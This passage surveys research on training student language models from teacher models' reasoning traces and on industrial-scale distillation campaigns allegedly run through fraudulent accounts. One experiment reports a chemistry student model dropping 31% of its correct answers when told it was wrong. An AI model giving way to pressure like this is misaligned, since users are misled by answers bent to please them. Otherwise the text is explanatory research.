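| s1, without added "Wait" | 1,000 | Gemini, proprietary | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | Several open models, and people | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| Hu's student | 920 | R1, open | 16.8 | 61.2 |

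The 16.8% base-model score for DeepSeek's student is Hu's measurement. Since all four students trained on text alone, the results for open teachers should also apply to any proprietary model whose full traces are visible.

A thousand reasoning traces also contain much more text than a thousand chat answers. Hu's student averaged about 14,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem. If the R1 answers used to train it were even half that long, the 920 examples contained more than 6 million tokens, over eight times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

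### What the student copies from a trace

Students improve even when many of the traces are wrong, so they may be learning something other than correct calculations. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* by damaging traces in different ways.

They first showed that training on ordinary traces worked. Training on 17,000 samples from R1 raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%. For the damage experiments, they used 4,618 correct maths traces from another open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained a separate student on each damaged version.

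In some versions, the team changed the content by replacing digits at random, so that a trace might contain "1 + 1 = 3", or by removing sentences with phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". They also trained a student on a similar number of traces that ended in wrong answers. In other versions, they changed the structure by having a model divide each trace into steps, then shuffling the steps, deleting some, or replacing some with steps from other problems. They left the polished solution after the trace unchanged.

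| Training data | Average over four maths tests | MATH500 only |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 54.2 | 84.8 |
| Undamaged traces | 66.3 | 89.2 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 88.6 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 | 85.6 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| All "wait" phrases removed | 63.0 | 86.6 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 81.8 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 79.2 |
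| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5 | 77.0 |

The paper prints an average of 56.7 for the student before training, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.

Damaging the structure did far more harm. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, and using steps from other problems left the student model well below where it had started. Students trained on shuffled traces still wrote long answers, so length doesn't explain the loss. More than 92% of their answers began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. They had copied the wording of careful reasoning without its order. This resembles the Berkeley result, in which student models copied ChatGPT's layout but were not as accurate.

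Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that the content has minimal impact. Undamaged traces raised the average by 12.1 points, and wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or about a quarter. With 70% of the digits replaced, the student lost about a third of the gain, and on MATH500 it kept less than a point of a 4.4-point gain. With every digit replaced, it could solve hardly any problems. Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so differences of 3 or 4 points in the average could also be due to chance.

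A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps. The model might have set up the equations properly, checked two cases and made a mistake in the third. So the finding that students can learn from such traces doesn't mean they would learn from bad reasoning. In the LIMO study, a student trained on the best-organised and most thoroughly checked solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the poorest solutions to the same problems.

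Hu's team found that their student often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does, while the base model and the models trained with reinforcement learning almost never did. When the team blocked these words, the student's accuracy fell somewhat but remained comparable, and it still changed its approach or expressed doubt in other ways. Like the results from traces with the phrases removed, this suggests that the student learned when to check its work and change course, and that the words are mostly a by-product.

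### Counting what a model can solve at all

None of these scores shows whether the students gained new ability or began to use an old one reliably. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, gets closer to an answer. A model that is given exactly *k* attempts may just be lucky or unlucky, so researchers draw a larger number of answers, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate:

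```
pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]
```

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them include no correct answer. Pass@3 for this problem is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. If the model gets every answer to a second problem wrong, its average pass@3 over the two problems is about 27%.

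Yue, Chen and colleagues used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows results for one 7B Qwen model on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
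| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's accuracy on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. The paper reports the same pattern for programming and for maths with images. One exception is the easier MATH500, where the trained model was slightly ahead after 150 steps even with 256 attempts (97.2% against 96.2%).

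R1's 7B student, by contrast, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a student model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher, whereas reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, mostly raised the probability of good solutions that the base model could already write.

The comparison somewhat favors the student, because its answers are much longer. In Hu's tests on AIME 2024, the student wrote about 12 times as many tokens per answer as the base model. If the ratio is similar for the 7B models, 256 attempts by the student use about as many tokens as 3,000 by the base model. The student's lead might shrink if both models were given the same number of tokens.

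To check for lucky guesses, the team also read the solutions to some problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. But reading the solutions doesn't catch every error. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The base model gets a negative number, fails again with a second method, and then reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. It adds the four totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 instead of 905.

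That solution used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. It still shows that a base model sometimes identifies an impossible result and starts again without having been trained to imitate a reasoning model.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* attributes such gains to new knowledge instead, because its second student, trained only on R1's solutions to problems the base model could already solve, lost its lead over the base model as the number of attempts grew. However, this restriction also removed the hardest problems, whose solutions may best show how to recover from a dead end, so the result doesn't rule out that R1's other solutions taught new methods.

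### Reasoning from a base model without a teacher

If a base model already contains good reasoning, it might be possible to bring it out without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how the model chooses its answers. They drew answers from a sharpened version of the base model's own probabilities:

```
p_sharpened(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^α
```

When α is greater than 1, answers that were already likely become more likely. Lowering the temperature differs because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins an answer with opening A 40% of the time and always continues it in the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with opening B, followed by one of three equally likely continuations. The complete answer that begins with A then has a probability of 40%, and each of the three that begin with B has a probability of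 20%.

With α = 2, opening A gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and opening B gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model now starts with A 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature instead squares the probability of each opening, giving 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so A's share falls to 31%. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours an opening that leads to one good solution over one that leads to several mediocre ones.

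Nobody can calculate the sharpened probabilities directly, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate them by revision:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares how probable the two versions are. It usually keeps the better one but sometimes accepts a worse one, so that the process doesn't get stuck.
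4. After several rounds, the model moves on to the next block.

The method needs no teacher, training data or way of checking answers. On three models, including two 7B Qwen base models, it came close to reinforcement learning on MATH500 and sometimes beat it on HumanEval and general questions. The reinforcement learning had used maths problems, which gave it less of an advantage on the other tasks. The method's repeated attempts also stayed more varied than those of the trained models. The rewriting is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with about the same accuracy.

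On harder problems the method seems to help much less. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that, with a 4B Qwen base model, the method solved 10.0% of the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than always taking the most probable token (11.1%). On AIME 2025 it solved 13.75%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for the most probable token. It also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

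A smaller model and a limit of 8,192 tokens may explain part of this. But the method can only favour answers to which the base model already assigns a high probability. Most base models probably assign a very low probability to a long trace with several changes of direction, even when it leads to the right answer. Raising that probability to the fourth power lowers it further relative to that of a short, confident solution.

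### Latent ability or new ability

Several researchers take the small size of these datasets as evidence that the models already had the ability. The LIMO team proposes that if a model has learned enough maths in pretraining, a few good examples of how to use that knowledge are enough to bring out complex reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result the same way. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count s1, LIMO and the sampling method among the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

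The starting model matters. When the LIMO team fine-tuned two Qwen models of the same size on the same 817 examples, the older one scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and the newer one scored 57.1%. The newer model had seen more and better maths and code in pretraining, but its developers had also changed its post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Li's team found a similar link between what students could do before and after training. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, training on R1's traces gave about the same accuracy as letting the untrained student answer 2 to 16 times and counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct. Students that did badly even with several attempts, such as Llama 3.1 8B, gained little from the traces. Elicitation would predict both results.

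On harder problems, the gain is larger than a few extra attempts by the base model could explain. Hu's base model solved 10.0% of the HMMT problems within eight attempts, while the student solved 34.6% on the first attempt and 65.0% within eight. One of the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed at 9.3% within eight, so more training alone doesn't guarantee such a rise. Eight attempts are too few to show that the base model could never solve the problems it missed, and s1 and LIMO mainly report single-attempt accuracy.

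The small number of examples is weaker evidence for elicitation than it looks, because a student model could learn a rule it had never followed before from a few hundred traces. A rule such as "if the result is impossible, go back and check the last assumption" takes very little text to teach and applies to almost any problem. The student would still need to know the maths, which would explain why the same traces help some models far more than others.

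The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The weak results on science questions and the damaged digits both suggest that the knowledge students use in their traces comes mostly from pretraining. Base models can also check their own work, but they do it rarely and often badly. Training on a teacher's traces makes them do it regularly over thousands of tokens, and a model that keeps correcting itself can solve problems that hundreds of separate short attempts would miss. In that sense the student gains a real capability, even if it already had most of the knowledge and skills involved.

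## What decides how much a student absorbs

DeepSeek's small students and LIMO's student gained a great deal from written reasoning, but other students gained little from similar data, and some got worse. The outcome depends partly on what the student could already do, and also on how the teacher writes, because a student that picks up another model's habits may not reason well with them.

### When a stronger teacher is a worse one

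A student may learn less from a teacher that is too far ahead of it, so the strongest teacher available, which an imitator would normally pick, can be the wrong choice. Researchers call this problem the capacity gap. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* found it in image classifiers in 2019. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reported a similar effect for written reasoning. It compared a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, and a teacher that writes short solutions with one that writes long ones. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved.

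In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) tested how much this matters when choosing a teacher. They took 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which large Qwen models beat small ones by more than 30 points on average, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. For each task, they trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a teacher's correct solutions to at most 150 questions.

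They counted a capacity gap when the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and lost this advantage as the students grew. Between a 14B and a 72B teacher, they found the pattern in 8 of the 11 tasks where training reliably helped. Between a teacher with short solutions and QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long ones, they found it in only 2 of 10. The average scores barely show it:

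| Teacher | All of the teacher's correct solutions | Only questions both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 32B, short solutions | 67.8 | 64.9 |
| QwQ 32B, long solutions | 69.1 | 66.1 |

The right-hand column is a fairer comparison of the teachers' explanations, because both teachers supply the same number of examples. The 14B teacher has a small lead over the 72B teacher there, mostly because of the smallest student. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the 0.5B student scored 44.0% with the 14B teacher and 39.7% with the 72B teacher. For the three larger students, the two teachers were within 2 points of each other.

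In practice, a stronger teacher also solves more questions, so its students get more examples. On a bracket-completion task, students of the 14B and 72B teachers differed by 18.5 points on average when each teacher supplied all its correct solutions, and by 0.25 points when both supplied solutions to the same questions. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore recommend the stronger teacher when the candidates differ substantially. They trained each student only once and had only about 100 test questions per task, so some of the 8 capacity gaps could be due to chance.

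### Whether the student can finish the teacher's solution

A large teacher may write "17 × 24 = 408" as a single step that a very small student can't do. Training then teaches the student to write some three-digit number at that point, much as training on birthdays it doesn't know teaches it to write some date.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measured how well students can follow a teacher's reasoning. They showed a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution, had it write the rest four times from each point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They used 1,000 solutions, 500 that looked easy for the smallest student and 500 that looked hard.

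| Student | All solutions | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.5% | 98.4% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

For the 0.6B student, the two halves were 66 points apart after a quarter of the solution and still 23 points apart after three quarters. Sometimes the student couldn't complete even the last few steps.

The difference between the halves was bound to shrink somewhat for larger students, because the team had chosen the hard half based on the smallest student's weaknesses. The test also involves no training, so it can't show how much a student would learn from a teacher's partial solution. It only shows whether the student can use one, which is useful to know before training.

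The paper's training results suggest that the two are related. Students were trained on the full next-token probabilities of a slightly larger teacher. On OlympiadBench, the 0.6B student gained 4.3 points, the 1.7B student gained 2.6, the 4B student gained nothing, and the 8B student lost a point.

Another experiment compared this method with ordinary training on the teacher's text. On a hard maths test, matching the probabilities did better by 15.8 points when the student struggled to continue the training solutions, and by 8.8 points when it could continue them. Anyone imitating a closed model has only the text, so a very small student probably loses most on the solutions it struggles to continue.

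### Students that got worse at maths

Kajitsuka's team also repeated the 2025 comparison of teachers on maths, but tested the students before training as well as after. In most cases the student scored higher before training. The students were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that their developer had already tuned, and they trained on about 4,500 to 5,400 correct solutions. The original comparison, in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested students only after training, so it largely measured how much each teacher lowered their scores.

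The amount of training also affected the result. The 2025 paper recommended mixing both teachers' solutions, but its mixed runs made only a tenth as many weight updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave a 7B student equally few updates on the large teacher's solutions alone, it did as well as or better than it did with the mix, so the apparent benefit of mixing came from updating the student less.

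QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the teachers in these tests, also generated the traces for the damage experiments, where training on the undamaged traces made a 32B Qwen student better at maths. The two groups used different problems, training settings and tests, any of which could explain the opposite results. Kajitsuka's team suggests that fine-tuning helps when a task requires something the student didn't learn in pretraining, and can overwrite useful abilities when the student is already good at the task. The results on BIG-Bench Hard fit this, since the team chose tasks on which the students started far behind.

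### Another model's ordinary chat answers

A student can get worse at maths even when the training data contains none. In experiments from May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to the everyday prompts in the Alpaca dataset, then tested each student on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some students did much worse on competition maths. Removing the few simple maths problems from the training data did not prevent the drop.

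The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while an olympiad solution takes many steps. Even within one maths benchmark, students lost more on the harder levels.

One of several explanations the researchers tested was that a student copies its teacher's level of ability along with its words. Weaker teachers did tend to do more harm, but Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are far stronger models. The fitted trend predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good.

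The drops in the students' performance were only weakly related to how improbable the teacher's answers were under the students' predictions before training. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were harder to predict than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm. These results weaken another possible explanation for the harm, that unfamiliar text causes large and erratic changes to the weights.

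To check whether training had damaged the model generally, the researchers trained students on a mix of answers like their own and answers like the teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each kind. Accuracy fell only when the prompt carried the teacher's label, so the students could still do the maths.

The researchers tentatively conclude that training pushes the student into a way of reasoning it has little practice with. Qwen models normally set out maths in formatted steps, but stopped after training on answers from Llama 8B, which rarely writes that way. Reinforcement learning had made the Qwen models good at solving problems in their own style, not in Llama's.

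The best evidence for this is how easily most students recovered. The researchers briefly trained each student on ordinary chat answers it had generated before it was trained on the teacher's output. This usually restored its maths scores quickly, although such answers could hardly have retaught it olympiad maths. Starting a solution with some text from the student's original version also helped. Qwen3 models lost less when they were trained only on the teacher's answers and then tested in their own separate reasoning mode.

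Style doesn't explain everything, though. With up to 64 attempts per problem, a damaged student narrowed its gap to the original but didn't close it. Llama 70B recovered only partly after training that had changed all of its weights. An odd style also isn't harmful in itself, since students trained on their own answers rewritten in pirate speech lost almost no maths ability. Perhaps changing how a student organises its steps does much more harm than changing its vocabulary.

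This may help explain why training on ShareGPT conversations raised untuned LLaMA's GSM8K score in 2023, while training on chat answers lowered the maths scores of some newer students. LLaMA had no well-practised way of solving problems to lose, whereas a student that has already been through reinforcement learning has one, so imitation can do more damage to a stronger, fully trained model.

### Longer traces on the wrong problems

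A student that copies long reasoning may also fail to learn which problems warrant it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1's six students in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first idiom describes someone who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk, fails, and forgets his own way of walking. The second describes a pupil who surpasses the teacher.

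Earlier research had found that reasoning models write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. Hu's team used arithmetic, logic and everyday causal questions with available human response times, and measured how closely each model's trace length followed those times.

| Models | Correlation of trace length with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
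| Its six students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Developers' tuned models of the same sizes | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students matched human effort much less closely than R1 did, and less closely than ordinary tuned models. But they were more accurate than the tuned models, so they hadn't lost their basic ability. The paper calls the tuned models the students' starting points, but DeepSeek trained most of its students from base models, so the tuned models are better described as closely related to the students.

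Hu and colleagues also report that students need about 2.44 times as many tokens as their relatives, after adjusting for accuracy, and conclude that they inflate every answer by a fixed factor regardless of difficulty. This conflicts with their main result. They correlated the logarithm of trace length with human times, and a fixed factor only adds a constant:

```
log(2.44 × length) = log(2.44) + log(length)
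```

If the students had lengthened every trace by the same amount, their correlation with human response times would have stayed at about 0.53, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. It fell to 0.34, so they must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in a pattern that human response times don't predict. That may still be a failure of judgement, but human response times are an imperfect guide to how much reasoning a model needs.

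### The same explanations in two chemistry students

The clearest comparison of students trained on identical data comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict the main product of a reaction. The teacher, an open model named Kimi K3, wrote explanations for 40,000 reactions with access to the recorded products.

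| | 8B student | 27B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| After training on the same explanations | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| Reactions that form a ring containing several elements, after training | 0.0% | 42.7% |

Kimi K3 scored 57.4% when it couldn't see the product, so the larger student beat its teacher by more than 20 points. The explanations therefore contained much more than the 8B student could absorb. Aneesh and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, but the two students differ in both size and training recipe, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

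Part of the 27B student's lead over its teacher, Kimi K3, comes from omissions in the dataset. Nearly all the test questions about reductions leave out the reagent that drives the reaction. Kimi K3 usually predicts no reaction and gets 2.6% of the reduction questions right. The student gets 67.0% right because it has learned from the recorded products that a reaction does occur.

The larger student also gained by learning to be brief. Before training, it finished its reasoning within the 16,384-token limit on only 41% of the questions, and 54% of those answers were correct. After training, it answered within a few hundred tokens. The teacher's concise style let it use knowledge it already had but had failed to turn into an answer within the limit.

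The smaller student's reasoning style changed just as much. Before training, all its traces contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After training, 12.6% did, close to the teacher's 10.6%. Its accuracy still rose by 30 points, so its earlier backtracking apparently hadn't helped much on this task.

When asked to consider alternatives, the trained student used backtracking phrases more than twice as often, but its accuracy did not change significantly. Students trained on shuffled traces similarly kept writing "Alternatively" without reasoning any better.

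The student was also easily talked out of correct answers. When told it was wrong, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and corrected only 6% of its wrong ones. When asked neutrally to review its answer, it abandoned 6% of the correct ones. After two further stages of training on its own outputs, being told it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points compared with a neutral review, up from 3.7 points before that training.

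The teacher's traces rarely show a model checking and revising an answer, which may be why the student handles criticism so badly. But the team didn't run the same test on the untrained model, which was only 1.2% accurate and so had almost no correct answers to abandon. The experiment therefore can't show that imitation caused the problem. The team also analysed reasoning habits only in the 8B student, by counting phrases from a fixed list.

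### Rewriting traces for the student

If unfamiliar reasoning is hard to learn from, rewriting a teacher's traces to resemble the student's own reasoning should help. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) tried this with 5,000 examples from coding sessions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Wang trained one copy of a 9B Qwen base model on Fable's reasoning and answers, and another on the same answers with different reasoning. A separate Qwen model, trained on traces from a larger Qwen model, wrote that reasoning to fit Fable's answers.

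On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, the score rose from 64.6% with Fable's own reasoning to 68.3% with the Qwen-style version. On MBPP+, a similar benchmark, it rose from 52.4% to 59.5%.

The HumanEval+ gain amounts to six problems in a single training run, and the scores were very unstable. The student trained on Fable's reasoning was ten points ahead at one checkpoint, fell to half its earlier score by a later one, and then recovered. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the Qwen-style version led at every checkpoint. Wang is also the sole author and is promoting a service that sells such traces.

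Another result casts doubt on familiarity as the whole explanation. The student scored only 47.0% and 24.6% when it trained on genuine reasoning and answers from the larger Qwen model, even though that reasoning was at least as familiar as the imitation of it. The answers also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate style, but training on text from the same family of models clearly isn't enough.

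Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, went further with REDIST, a method that starts from the student's own attempts. The student drafts an answer to a question that requires combining facts from supplied passages, and a larger model corrects the draft against those passages. REDIST then selects the version that best leads a frozen copy of the student to the right answer, and the student trains on the selected versions.

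They trained an 8B Qwen student on one benchmark, MuSiQue, and also tested it on another, 2WikiMultiHopQA, scoring both by exact match.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Correct answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's correct drafts, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Student's drafts, chosen by the frozen copy | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| New reasoning, written without seeing the drafts | 55.4 | 48.3 |
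| Student's drafts, corrected (REDIST) | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Training the student on reasoning that the larger model wrote from scratch lowered its score on the second benchmark, while training it on the larger model's corrections to its own drafts raised that score by 17 points. The larger model had the same passages and the same access to correct answers in both cases. On the benchmark the student had trained on, the two methods' scores differed by only 3 points, so testing only on familiar questions would have missed most of the effect.

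The larger model was also a Qwen, so the style of its model family can't explain the difference. The drafts show the larger model how the student sets out a problem and which mistakes it makes. Correcting those mistakes may help as much as keeping the familiar style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Because the passages supply the facts, the experiment also doesn't show whether rewriting helps a student learn new knowledge.

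### Rewording traces so that they teach less

Rewording a trace can also make it worse for training a student while leaving it useful to people. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for a way for companies to show users their models' reasoning without helping imitators. They removed self-talk such as "Hmm" and "let's see", and moved each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it.

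In the bakery problem, a reordered trace begins "There are 369 rolls left" and then gives the working. A reader gets the same information in either order, but a model that has learned to write this way must produce 369 before doing the calculation.

The team trained Qwen students on about 17,000 traces in either form. The average covers two maths benchmarks, one programming benchmark and one science benchmark.

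| Student | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, reworded | Average, original | Average, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (maths version) | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| 7B (maths version) | 32.7 | 22.1 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 43.8 | 25.8 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| 32B | 54.2 | 46.9 | 69.8 | 63.7 |

Using more reworded traces didn't solve the problem. The 7B student averaged 43.6 after training on a different set of 114,000 reworded traces, compared with 49.9 after training on 17,000 originals. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the reworded traces about as informative as the originals.

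Ding and colleagues report no separate results for the two changes. In the experiments with damaged traces, removing phrases such as "wait" had lowered a student's score by only about 3 points on average, so the reordering probably caused most of the harm.

Moving the conclusion of a finished answer to the start changes its style but not whether it is right. In a reasoning trace, however, a model that writes its conclusion first does so before working through the problem. Style and capability are therefore partly the same thing in reasoning traces, and a student's score measures what it can do in its current style. A student that does worse after imitation may still have the ability it seems to have lost, which researchers can check by having it solve the same problems in its old style.

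## Distillation of commercial models at industrial scale

Most imitators in early 2023 worked with tens of thousands of conversations. Since then, US companies have accused Chinese developers of collecting many millions of exchanges with commercial models and using them to train competing models. If broad imitation works at a large enough scale, the effect should be visible in these models, but most of the evidence comes from the accusers.

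### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs.

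In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave new counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Reported purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for agentic tasks and software engineering |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces; answers for its own customers |
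| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces; answers for its own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces; cleaning and grading training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | New answers to its users' conversations and coding sessions |

That month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six of them and dates their campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok back to at least late 2024. It lists abilities including reasoning, maths, software engineering, legal tasks and writing. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development.

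In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data collected in such attacks by about 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, begun in July, to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

### How the volume compares with 2023

The Berkeley team's broad dataset contained about 87,000 conversations and answers, so the count for Alibaba is roughly 1,700 times as large. But an exchange can be a one-line answer or a long coding session, and the difference matters a lot. The figures in RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* show how much:

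| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | About 10 million | About 190 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025), reasoning traces | 1.2 million | About 10 billion | About 8,300 |

OpenThoughts 3 has 23 times as many prompts as Alpaca but about 1,000 times as many tokens.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, tried to convert the February exchange counts into tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns would have produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is at least 1,000 times the 150 million tokens in Berkeley's largest dataset, and 15% to 40% as much text as Meta used to pretrain the smaller LLaMA models. By 2023 standards, the campaigns may have approached the scale that Gudibande and colleagues thought broad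 imitation would need.

The amount of useful text is probably much smaller. A coding agent usually resends the whole session with each new request, so most of the text in one exchange can be repeated in the next. Many exchanges also served other purposes. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's requests over one ten-day period were for cleaning text it had already collected, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments. Both uses can improve a model, but neither involves training it to copy the teacher's text. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these for training.

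### Evidence for collection, training and gain

A company could collect Claude's outputs without training on them, or train on them without improving its model. The public evidence of collection is the strongest, and the evidence that training on the outputs improved a model is the weakest.

Anthropic, which can see the requests sent to its service, says it attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. OpenAI and US agencies report similar activity, so some of it probably did happen. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the counts are the providers' allegations and that nobody has independently verified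 them.

Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It also says SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic saw some of the training work directly, but it has published only a description of it. It is more cautious about Zhipu, saying the company "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training pipeline.

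Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, a clue that outsiders can check. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text. A model could also pick up the habit from Claude's answers on public web pages, so the clue doesn't show how much text a developer used or where it came from.

The federal advisory's claims about training are less reliable than their confident wording suggests. It lists 12 models, including GPT-5, that it says DeepSeek used "to train their R1 and V3 models". But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but the advisory doesn't say so. It also states that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out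 too late to have had much effect on K3. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to distil Fable, which Zhipu abandoned.

None of these disclosures compares a Chinese model trained on the collected text with the same model trained without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

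The accusers' own experiments come closest to measuring a gain. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI ran a similar test on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces beat those trained on summaries, after some reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning.

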